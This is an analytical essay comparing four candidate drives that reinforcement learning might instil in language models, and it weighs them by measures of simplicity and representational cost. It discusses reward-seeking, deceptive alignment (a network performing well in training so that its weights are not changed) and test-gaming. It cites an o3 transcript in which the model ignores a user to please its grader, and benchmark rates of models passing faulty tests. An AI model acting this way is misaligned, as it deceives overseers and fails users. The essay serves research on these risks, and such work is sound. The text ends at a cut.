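# Simplicity and representational cost of four candidate drives: grader approval, task completion, user intent and outcome pursuit

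## Four drives that fit the same training data

A neural network trained by reward on many different tasks may acquire one general drive, meaning a computation that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. Four candidates recur in writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend: winning the grader's approval, completing the stated task, doing what the user meant, and pursuing outcomes in the world. All four fit nearly the same training data, but they could lead to very different behaviour in new situations. One way to judge which drive training is likely to produce is to estimate how simply the network could represent each one, on the theory that training tends to find solutions with simple representations.

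### How a network could come to have a drive

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the network has learned. Its activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra describes training as a search for good weights. The network attempts an example and receives a score, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the score would have been slightly higher. This happens millions or billions of times. Nobody specifies how the network should produce good scores, and developers usually know little about how it does.

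Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text and in the process builds up a world model, which is stored knowledge of how things are and what follows from what. Then, in reinforcement learning, the network acts, such as by writing a program or answering a question, and a grader gives the action a numerical score called the reward. The grader may be a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare its output with an expected value), a reward model (a second network that has learned to predict human ratings), a human rater, or a mix. The network can also learn to predict how the grader will score an action. The part of the world model that makes this prediction is called the grader model.

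Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume roughly this recipe, with reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, and ask what goals it would produce. A goal in their sense does not need a separate module. A single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, though they leave open to what extent existing networks do so.

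A drive towards high marks helps on every task that is marked, so each of those tasks can strengthen it, whereas a habit of closing every bracket helps only with code. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, an online post that models how reward-seeking might emerge, adds that diverse training favours such general patterns provided that an update made in one environment changes behaviour in others. There is some evidence of such transfer. Ngo and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that was trained to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French as well. They suggest that "follow instructions" may be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English". The example suggests that the model learned something general, but it doesn't show what, because a network that had learned to please raters might also have followed French instructions.

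Instead of a single drive, a model could have a patchwork of drives and habits, each tied to particular contexts, that together earn high reward. One habit might handle bug reports and another essay questions, with no common drive behind them. A patchwork could do very well if training used only a few kinds of task and grader. It is weak on unfamiliar tasks, for which it has no habit yet.

### What each drive is for

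The thing that a drive favours is its object, and the four drives differ only in their objects.

Grader approval is a drive toward a high score from whatever grades the current episode (one attempt at one task). Many sources call a network with this drive a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applies the term only to the extent that a network represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Earning a lot of reward is not enough, since a network can do that without any concept of reward. The study includes a transcript from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model in which the user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model disregards the request in order to satisfy the grader. The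 researchers picked their transcripts by hand, so this one illustrates the drive but does not show how common it is.

Task completion is the drive to meet the current task's success condition as stated. If the instructions ask for a summary of under a hundred words, a ninety-nine-word summary meets the length condition, even if the reader would plainly have preferred thirty.

User intent is the drive to do what the person who set the task wanted, including what they left unsaid. The person who asked for the summary probably also wanted it to be accurate, but thought that was too obvious to mention.

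Outcome pursuit is a drive to bring about a particular state of the world, and it can be assigned or lasting. In the assigned form, the current task determines the state, such as a website being back online, and the next task sets another. This is close to task completion, but the two differ when the task's stated condition doesn't match the outcome, as when a status page is green while the site is down. In the lasting form, the network seeks the same outcome whatever task it is given. Cotra imagines a network that learns to design drugs and in the process develops a drive to understand physics and chemistry. Once it knows enough to recognise that it is in training, it designs good drugs to preserve that drive, because poor performance would lead to further changes to its weights. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

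The lasting form therefore produces behaviour that wins approval, though approval is not its goal. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking, terminal when approval is the end goal and instrumental when it serves another goal, because the two look alike under oversight. Estimates of representational cost need to separate them, since the instrumental case involves an extra aim and extra reasoning.

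An older analogy from Cotra divides similar drives into three types. She compares the developer to an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run the family company and may end up with a saint, a sycophant or a schemer. Saints resemble models driven by user intent, and schemers resemble models driven by lasting outcome pursuit. Sycophants include both people who want to make the child happy and people who satisfy the letter of the instructions, so they cover grader approval and task completion.

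### A coding agent and one wrong test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, for a function that computes parking charges. The first hour is free and each further hour costs 2 euros. The agent's reward is one point for each of ten tests its code passes, plus 0 to 5 points from a reward model that reads the code.

Suppose first that all ten tests are right. Clean code that follows the tariff passes them all, and if the reward model gives it 4 points, the total is 14. A network with any of the four drives would write this code, because it gets the high score, meets the stated condition, does what the user wanted, and makes drivers pay the right amount. A network that pursues some lasting outcome and understands its training would also write it to avoid being altered.

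Suppose the test writer forgot the free hour in one test, so that its expected charge for three hours is 6 euros instead of 4. Correct code passes the other nine tests and gets 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13. Code that follows the tariff but has an exception for exactly three hours passes all ten and scores 10 + *r*, where *r* is the reward model's score for code with such an odd exception. This code scores higher than correct code if *r* is above 3, meaning that the reward model deducts less than one point for the exception.

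| Drive | Object in this task | Choice when one test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader approval | The highest total score | Adds the exception if it predicts that *r* is above 3 |
| Task completion | The success condition in the instructions | Follows the tariff if the instructions ask for the tariff; adds the exception if they ask for all tests to pass |
| User intent | What the user wanted from the function | Follows the tariff and points out the faulty test |
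| Outcome pursuit, assigned form | Drivers pay the right charge | Follows the tariff, and may correct the test to protect the code later |
| Outcome pursuit, lasting form | Some outcome unrelated to parking | Adds the exception where a higher score serves that outcome |

One wrong test distinguishes only some of the candidates. Grader approval and the lasting form of outcome pursuit still lead to the same choice. User intent and the assigned form of outcome pursuit also agree in most respects. Task completion can match either pair, depending on a few words in the prompt.

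Faulty tests also occur in practice. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a method that detects conflicts between a coding task's description and its tests and proves them with the proof checker Lean. It includes certificates for conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub repositories.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also introduces such conflicts, by altering tests in existing coding benchmarks so that a model can pass only by violating the written specification. When one expected value was changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real multi-file software, but only 2.9% of those drawn from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. On a LiveCodeBench variant in which two tests contradict each other, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% when the prompt told the model to stop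 and report flawed tests.

That drop looks like task completion, because the new prompt changes the stated condition. It fits grader approval about as well if the model treats the prompt as evidence of what earns a good score. One of the looser prompts required only that the code follow the specification and didn't mention passing tests, yet GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time. A strict reading of task completion doesn't predict that, but a looser one might, since the agents also received feedback about failed tests and could have taken passing them as part of the job.

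A preference for tests is still hard to interpret when neither the tests nor the documentation is marked as correct. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 67 pairs of conflicting behaviours for small programming tasks. They described one behaviour in the documentation and the other in visible tests, then swapped them so that each appeared equally often in both places. Among answers that could be attributed to one source, the share that followed the tests ranged from 16.5% for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, to 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that usually follows the tests might be guessing what a grader will approve. It might equally be treating the tests as the more exact statement of the task, or as better evidence of what the user wanted, which is often sensible.

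### Why the data cannot decide

When the tests are right, the four drives fit the training data equally well. Højmark and colleagues make this point about two of them, noting that a network that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Identical behaviour earns identical reward, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Where training includes wrong tests, reward favours some drives over others. For the rest of the training data, the result depends on inductive bias, a training process's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

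Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) illustrates this with an image classifier, an example he credits to Cotra. In the training data, every image in one class shows a blue shape of one form, and every image in the other shows a red shape of a different form. A classifier that learned colour and one that learned form would both be perfect in training, but they would give opposite answers once the colours were swapped. Hubinger says the network always turns out to have learned colour.

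Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a careful version of the experiment. They trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together across three classes, then tested them on images that broke the link. In all three network designs, over ten random starting points, the answers matched colour almost perfectly. They also put the underlying logic in terms of sets. Let Θ_diag be all the settings of the weights that classify the training images correctly, and let Θ_colour and Θ_shape be the settings that go by colour or by shape on every image, linked or not. Then

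Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag, and Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅.

Perfect training performance guarantees only that the network is somewhere in Θ_diag. Similarly, the settings that earn the coding agent full reward on correctly tested tasks include some for each drive. The parking task with its faulty test corresponds to the image with swapped colours.

Hubinger's "always" is too strong. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, studied models that learn a category from a single example after training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models tended to match images by shape rather than colour, but the strength of this tendency varied greatly between copies that differed only in their random seed. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) reviews related work on shape and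 texture, in which changing the training data can substantially shift the measured preference. These shifts matter for drives because a language model goes through long pretraining before reinforcement learning, while the networks of Scimeca and colleagues started from random weights. Their result is good evidence that bias determines what a network learns when the data do not, but weak evidence about which drive that bias would favour. According to the shape-and-texture work, a network whose answers follow texture may also encode shape internally. Similarly, a network that acts on grader approval may have a good representation of what the user meant.

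The four drives are idealisations, and a real network may mix them. Ngo and colleagues expect that one network could learn several goals, some matching human preferences and some not, which interact in complicated ways in new situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rough rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. Each drive also has close variants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, and that a whole family of similar goals is plausible for the same reason. A mixture can be simple to represent if its parts are crude habits, but unlike with a single drive, the network must also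 represent which part applies where.

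## Choosing a measure of simplicity

Whether one drive is simpler than another, or than a mixture of drives, depends on how simplicity is measured. Researchers have used the length of a program, the number of weights in use, the share of possible weight settings that give the same behaviour, the size of the weights, and how precisely training has to set them. These measures often agree, but each depends on some choice, such as a programming language or a starting distribution, that could reverse a close comparison. All of them treat behaviour as a function f from the network's inputs to its outputs.

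### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed general-purpose computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applies this to a neural network by imagining its algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python and measuring the length of the code. The result does not depend on how a particular network arranges its weights. No procedure finds the shortest program for every function, so researchers use compression software to get a rough estimate.

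The choice of language is a deeper problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. Suppose an unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Two candidates that fit are

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

They differ elsewhere. For example, f₁(0) is 0 and f₂(0) is 9. Most people would guess f₁, which is much shorter in ordinary notation. But in a language that had f₂ built in as an operation g, f₂ would take one symbol and f₁ would become g(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Similarly, grader approval would be the simplest drive in a language with a built-in command for "whatever the grader approves", and user intent would be the simplest in a language with a command for "whatever the user intends".

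The choice of language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant is the same for every f, so it hardly matters when complexities are very large. Carlsmith is not sure that we can ignore it when comparing goals. His doubt is reasonable, because a translator might take thousands of bits and two drives might differ by far fewer.

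### Measures taken from the network

Carlsmith mostly uses what he calls parameter simplicity, on which an algorithm is simpler if the network encodes it with fewer parameters (weights). This avoids the choice of a programming language and concerns a resource that training really does have to allocate. He leaves open how to measure it. One difficulty is that a weight can be non-zero and barely matter. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, deals with this by multiplying the size of each weight by its influence on the output:

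R_lin(w) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| · ‖∂f_w/∂wᵢ‖.

A weight with no influence adds nothing to the sum. By an approximate argument, one could keep only about R_lin²/ε² of the connections and change the output by only about ε. Jacot's proofs link a more complicated version of this sum to the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates the function. The link is loose, because minimising the sum guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. The sum also does not separate a drive from everything else the network computes, because the same weight may serve several purposes.

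Another approach is to draw weights at random and see how often the network computes f. If p(w) is the distribution of the weights, the share of parameter space that implements f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[N_w = f] p(w) dw,

where the bracket equals 1 if the network with weights w computes f and 0 otherwise. Taking −log₂ P(f) turns this share into bits, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws costs 10 bits. For very small networks researchers can estimate the share by sampling. For a large language model they can't, since random weights would practically never produce one that works.

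The weight norm is easier to connect with ordinary training. For a function f, let

R(f) = min ‖w‖² over all weights w that compute f,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The minimum is there because many settings compute the same function. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it changes the norm but not the output. Developers usually train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so functions that need only small weights have an advantage.

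Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects this norm to program length. The theorem covers networks that apply one block of computation repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision δ. For these,

R(f)/δ² ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

meaning that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If K(f) is 2²⁰, or about a million bits, the right-hand side is about 52,000. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight carries information as well as its value. Musat used language models extensively to construct the proofs, which is a reason for some caution until others have checked them. Even if they are right, the theorem is too coarse to rank similar drives. The ratio can approach 1 while the gap between the two sides keeps growing, so a difference of fifty bits between drives would disappear in the error.

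The last measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings behave identically. Let w* be the weights at a point where the loss, the error that training reduces, is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings do about as well as w*, so it takes fewer bits to specify one that is good enough.

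*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-parameter models. If both parameters matter in the ordinary way, λ is 1, and making the tolerance a hundred times smaller leaves a hundredth of the volume. If one parameter has no effect, λ is 1/2, and a tenth of the volume remains. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the description length of a good enough model of n data points grows as λ log n. Researchers can estimate λ, but not P(f), for models with billions of parameters. However, λ describes a whole network on a particular set of data, so using it to compare drives would require two networks that differ in little besides their drives.

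### Starting from a pretrained network

These definitions measure how much it takes to build f from nothing, but reinforcement learning usually starts with a network that already encodes a great deal of information. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate why this matters by listing ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*. A sender can transmit the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the recipient knows the play by heart. The message gets shorter as the recipient's knowledge and tools supply more of the text.

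Conditional description length captures this. If w₀ stands for the pretrained weights, K(f | w₀) is the number of extra bits that specify f to someone who already has w₀. The total cost of the network and its drive is roughly

K(w₀, f) ≈ K(w₀) + K(f | w₀).

The first term is very large, but it is the same for every drive, so it cancels when drives are compared. Carlsmith makes the same point about goals, following earlier work by Hubinger and others. A capable model has to understand its task and how it earns reward whatever it pursues, so only the extra complexity of pursuing one of these things should count.

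The other measures have natural conditional versions too.

| Measure | Cost from scratch | Cost from pretrained weights w₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits that specify f | Extra bits that specify f once w₀ is known |
| Parameters used | Weights that f needs | Weights that have to change |
| Share of parameter space | How often random weights give f | How often random changes to w₀ give f |
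| Weight norm | Smallest ‖w‖² | Smallest ‖w − w₀‖² |
| Local learning coefficient | λ of a network that computes f | Difference in λ between networks trained from w₀ |

The two costs can differ greatly. Aghajanyan and others, cited by Urdshals and colleagues, studied RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. They reached about 90% of the full model's performance on a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which could shift many weights at once.

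The conditional version is therefore the right one for drives. It also makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because the network's own concepts supply the vocabulary. Some arbitrariness remains, since we still need a rule for how a few bits pick out a concept and make it guide behaviour. The weight norm is somewhat less appealing here, because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, not towards w₀.

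### Speed cost

A drive also uses computation each time the network acts. The amount is separate from the drive's description length, and reducing one can increase the other. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation would fit on a page, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. A table with the best move for every position would give an answer immediately, but it would be too large for any computer to store.

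The size of a logic circuit lies between these measures, because a circuit needs a component for every operation it performs. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the program runs for much longer than its length would suggest. Similarly, each layer of a standard language model has its own weights, so a calculation that repeats one step ten times in a single pass needs about ten copies of that step. A model that writes out its reasoning can reuse the same weights for every word, so it can calculate for longer without additional weights.

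The lasting form of outcome pursuit involves extra reasoning about why reward helps and when to stop cooperating. Carlsmith describes a simplified analysis by Hubinger in which all models share the same world model and planning procedure and differ only in their goals. In that analysis, the extra reasoning takes time but adds nothing to the length of the model's description. Carlsmith replies that it might also need extra parameters, particularly if the network does not neatly separate goals from planning. An estimate should therefore give both time and description length, and it should not assume that a drive with a short goal has a short algorithm.

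### Do trained networks prefer simple functions?

Simplicity helps predict which drive training will produce only if training tends to find simple solutions. It might do so because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing. This is plausible, but the benefit would be small if the network has spare capacity.

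There is more direct evidence from small networks. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, recount, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied networks with random weights in 2018 and found that complex functions were exponentially rare. A theoretical result called the Levin bound has the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)),

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on f. Each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum share of parameter space. This is only an upper limit, so complex functions have to be rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

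The 2018 experiments replaced K(f) with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low for strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. Their bound has the form 2^(−aK + b), where the constants a and b set how steeply the share falls. The experiments could not establish that this bias made networks generalise well, because there was no good way to vary the bias and observe the effect.

Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of neural networks' bias toward simple functions by changing the spread of the random initial weights, σ_w. A larger spread weakened the bias in their networks, which had ten layers of 40 units and tanh activation functions. The functions took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers measured the bias by drawing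 100 million random weight settings.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a function picked at random from these does no better than chance on the test half. Networks with σ_w = 1 did well when the target function was simple, while those with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

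The σ_w = 8 networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But this bias did not offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions with complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those near zero. By the same arithmetic, a simple drive may be more likely than any particular complicated one but less likely than all the complicated ones together.

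These shares come from random weights, but they also predicted what training would find. If training worked like random sampling followed by discarding everything that doesn't fit the data S, any two functions f and g that fit would keep their original odds:

P(f | S)/P(g | S) = P(f)/P(g).

Mingard and colleagues used this idea to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and their predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent over 1,000 random starts. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cites earlier work from the same group as evidence that the route training takes matters little. In the 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. A larger σ_w again made the networks generalise worse, but they were too large for the full calculation.

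For language models, the evidence is about how well measures of simplicity agree. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models, which are open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. They repeated this at many points in training. The number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98), though they excluded some points in training from the fit. This is good evidence that λ measures compressibility, but it doesn't show that training prefers a low λ. In fact, λ rose during training, presumably because the models were learning more. The estimates also depend on technical settings, and nobody knows the true λ of such large models.

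The preference found in Boolean networks may not hold for every design. Musat studied very wide looped networks with independently drawn weights and found that either networks with small weights almost never occur, or almost every network runs forever without giving output. The smallest weight norm can therefore track program length even when random weights do not favour short programs.

### Objections to simplicity as a predictor

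Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound may have almost no content. Suppose half of all random weight settings computed the same patternless set of answers. A code designed for that distribution could give this set a one-bit name, which would make it "simple". Ebtekar and colleagues make the general point that for any probability distribution, there is a code that gives likelier things shorter names. If simplicity means only having a short name in such a code, then training prefers simple functions by definition.

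Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for cases where "simpler" only means "more probable". In his example, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", so one could call it simpler, but that would add no information beyond the probability. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, is informative only if one can measure simplicity without first looking at the probabilities.

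The experiments on Boolean functions meet that condition. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends only on the string of answers, so the rigged jumble would still count as complex and would break the pattern. Carlsmith himself finds these results more substantive than the bound. The objection is much stronger against the bound when it comes to pretrained models, because of the constant. For a distribution P that a computer can calculate, the bound in full is

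P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(P) + O(1)),

where K(P) is the length of a description of the distribution itself. That description is short for a small network with random weights. For random changes to a language model, it includes billions of pretrained weights, so K(P) can easily exceed K(f) and the bound then rules out nothing. Conditioning on w₀ removes this term, which is another reason to use the conditional version.

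Carlsmith also raises an objection specific to goals. Simple beliefs are often a good bet because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. If training favours simplicity for this reason, the reason does not apply to goals, because there are no correct goals for a network to discover unless some form of moral realism is true. He compares training that favours simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, out of a habit that makes sense only where there are facts.

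This objection weakens the justification for a simplicity preference more than the claim that networks have one. The preference can persist where it does no good, as in the σ_w = 1 networks, which usually settled on functions simpler than their targets even though this produced errors. The argument about spare parameters also doesn't depend on whether a goal is correct. But the objection does mean that neural networks' success at predicting the world is only weak evidence that they acquire simple goals.

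Carlsmith also points out that a strong preference for simplicity could give a network a goal unrelated to its training. If the simplest lasting goal, given a full understanding of the world, happened to be maximising hydrogen, training on games about gold coins might produce a network with that goal. He doubts this, and it does seem implausible that a goal with no role in training would be selected because it is a few bits shorter. One could reply that concepts that matter in training become easier for the network to use, but this would help both grader approval and the intended goal, since training makes both prominent.

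### From random networks to reinforcement learning

Like the image networks that learned colour, the networks in the Boolean experiments started with random weights, which limits what they can show about a pretrained model. For example, replying to questions in fluent French is a very complex function for a random network, but a pretrained model needs only a small change to do it. The relevant quantity is how often small changes to w₀ would produce each drive, and the Boolean experiments did not measure anything like it. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces, in addition to any initial preference for simplicity.

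The source of the training data also matters. The Boolean experiments used fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the examples come from the network's own attempts, so training can reinforce only what the network tries. If a model never acts on a guess about its grader, the drive for grader approval earns no reward, however simple it would be to represent. Hubinger also notes that identical reinforcement learning runs can end with very different performance, which would be odd if they all settled on the simplest solution.

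It is still reasonable to expect a drive that takes many more bits to specify to be less likely, other things being equal. How much each bit changes the probability is much less certain. With a = 1 in the Boolean formula, and if both drives' probabilities reached the formula's upper limit, a ten-bit advantage would mean odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the simpler drive. In reinforcement learning on a language model, the same ten bits might matter much less than an early habit that happened to earn reward.

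## Counting the bits each drive needs

Conditional description length is the number of extra bits needed to specify a drive once the pretrained network is given. Estimating it requires deciding which parts of a network all the candidate drives share, then adding up the bits for the rest. Most of those bits specify a pointer to one of the network's existing concepts, plus corrections for cases in which the drive's choice differs from the one that training rewarded. The pointer probably takes few bits, but the corrections can take far more unless a short rule covers them or training leaves the errors in place.

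### Dividing the network into parts

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats a model as a world model, an optimisation procedure that works out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself. In terms of description length,

K(network) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimisation procedure) + K(goal).

He assumes that the training tasks require the same understanding and planning ability from every successful network, so the candidates differ only in their goals. He also represents each type of network by its simplest member. This approximation is poor when the more complicated members are numerous enough to outweigh the simplest one, as they were in some of the Boolean networks that Mingard and colleagues studied.

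Hubinger compares several goals that would all produce good behaviour in training. A network could store a complete definition of what its trainers want, which takes more bits the more complicated their wishes are. It could store a pointer to something in the world that reveals those wishes. Or it could store any simple lasting goal, such as collecting gold coins, and infer each time that pleasing its trainers will lead to more coins later. Hubinger concludes that the lasting goal takes the fewest bits if the trainers want something complicated, because its length does not depend on what they want. The network infers their wishes in its activations, so its weights don't have to store them as a goal.

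But if a network that pursues coins can reliably work out what its trainers want, so that it can collect coins later, a network driven by user intent could use the same procedure and take the result as its goal. The comparison is then between a pointer to coins and a pointer to that result. Hubinger's conclusion is more convincing if the world model is extremely compact, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, with everything else worked out as needed. Such a network would have no ready-made concept of a user's wishes to point to. A pretrained language model seems to have one, since it has to predict a lot of text about what people want.

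Another objection is that a preference for simplicity would apply to the whole program, not just the goal. In chess, a few lines of code can define checkmate. A program that searches every continuation uses that definition directly, so you could make it play to lose by editing only those lines. A network that plays by learned judgement stores a lot of information about which positions are promising for a player trying to win, and most of this would have to change along with the goal. Separating the goal from the rest of the program therefore suits a network whose planning works equally well for any goal. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to look quite like this, but uses the separation because it is easy to analyse.

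One can partly meet the objection by counting everything the drive adds. For a drive D, given the pretrained network, the cost is

C(D) = pointer(D) + machinery(D) + corrections(D).

The machinery is the extra computation the network must store to choose actions based on the concept. It may be similar for all four drives, since each requires the network to predict an action's result and compare it with a target. The lasting form of outcome pursuit might need more machinery if the network's general planning does not already include reasoning about training.

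### The price of a pointer

One way to estimate the length of a pointer is to imagine that reinforcement learning adds a short program written in the network's own vocabulary. The program can call functions that pretraining has already built, such as one that predicts how a person would respond to a message. Only the names used to call these functions and any raw data in the program count toward its length.

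An efficient code gives short names to things that come up often, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. If the network's internal code is efficient in this sense, the cost of calling a concept x is about

cost(x) ≈ −log₂(uses of x / uses of all concepts).

A concept that accounts for one use in 256 takes 8 bits to specify, and one that accounts for one use in about a million takes 20. Each halving of frequency adds one bit. A use here is a call within the network's own computation, so a concept's frequency need not match how often the word for it appears in the training text. A reference to a grader is unsurprising after "the score given by" and should take few bits there, so a better estimate replaces the concept's overall frequency with its probability given what comes before it.

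A drive may need several concepts. An instruction that combines four concepts at 15 bits each takes 60 bits. If people often discuss the combination, the network may have a single concept for it, and picking out any one of the trillion best-known things takes only about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. English has a short phrase, "what she meant", for "what the user wanted, including what they left unsaid", so a model trained on English probably has a corresponding concept.

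Training data can therefore change how many bits a drive needs. When more of the data depends on a concept, the network should model the concept better and more of its computation should refer to it, which shortens the pointer. A strong version of this conjecture is that doubling the number of examples that need a concept shortens its pointer by one bit. A more cautious version requires the new examples to use the concept in new ways, since repeating the same uses would add little further computation around it. Articles about a drive, including those that warn against it, could have a similar effect by giving the network a ready-made concept of it. A large literature on models that exploit their graders might therefore slightly reduce the number of bits needed to represent grader approval.

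The effect should be small, however. If each doubling of use saves one bit, a thousandfold increase saves only about ten bits. It is also unclear which drive would benefit most, because reinforcement learning on code makes the grader and the user's request equally relevant in every episode.

These estimates assume that a network works like a program with named functions, stores that program as compactly as possible, and can call any part of it from any other. Current networks probably don't work like this. In a real network, pointing to a concept would mean strengthening the connections between the activations that represent it and those that select actions. The number of bits needed might depend on how accessible the concept is at the relevant layer, and frequency may predict that only roughly.

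### Why a complex concept can have a short pointer

Representing user intent may take only a small share of a large model's capacity, even though human wishes are complicated. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept would then take at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving out honesty would save about a millionth of the model's capacity. A particular concept could take more than the average, but Carlsmith considers the figures conservative and notes that an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words.

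Even this small saving isn't available, because every capable network needs the concept anyway, and the number of bits needed to use a concept as a goal need not grow with its complexity. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, an instruction to pursue wabi-sabi is as short as an instruction to pursue pleasure.

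The two costs could still be related if the network stored simple concepts where they are easiest to look up. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which pleasure takes 23 parameters and is entry 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355. Specifying entry 15 takes about 4 bits, and specifying entry 125,355 takes about 17. Even in this example, where the simpler concept has the shorter pointer, a difference of nearly 10,000 parameters in storage becomes a difference of only about 13 bits in the pointer. If pointer length instead depends on frequency of use, a complex concept that the network uses often could have a shorter pointer than a simple one it rarely uses.

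Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on the bits needed to point to a goal. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. A different 50-bit string for each would be enough, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If one parameter stores one bit, a pointer of average length would take up at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. An unusually obscure concept could need a longer pointer, but concepts as prominent in training as the user's request or the grader's score are unlikely to be that obscure.

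The lasting form of outcome pursuit has one advantage here. Many different lasting outcomes would give a network a reason to perform well in training, so the network can have whichever is easiest to point to. In Carlsmith's database, the goal that the trainers specified might be entry 12,634 (roughly 14 bits) and reward entry 35,364 (roughly 16 bits), while some suitable lasting outcome could be among the first 100 (roughly 7 bits). An advantage of 7 to 9 bits would matter if every bit halved a drive's probability, but Carlsmith doubts that the picture of pointers and databases is accurate enough to rely on.

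### The cost of a wrong pointer

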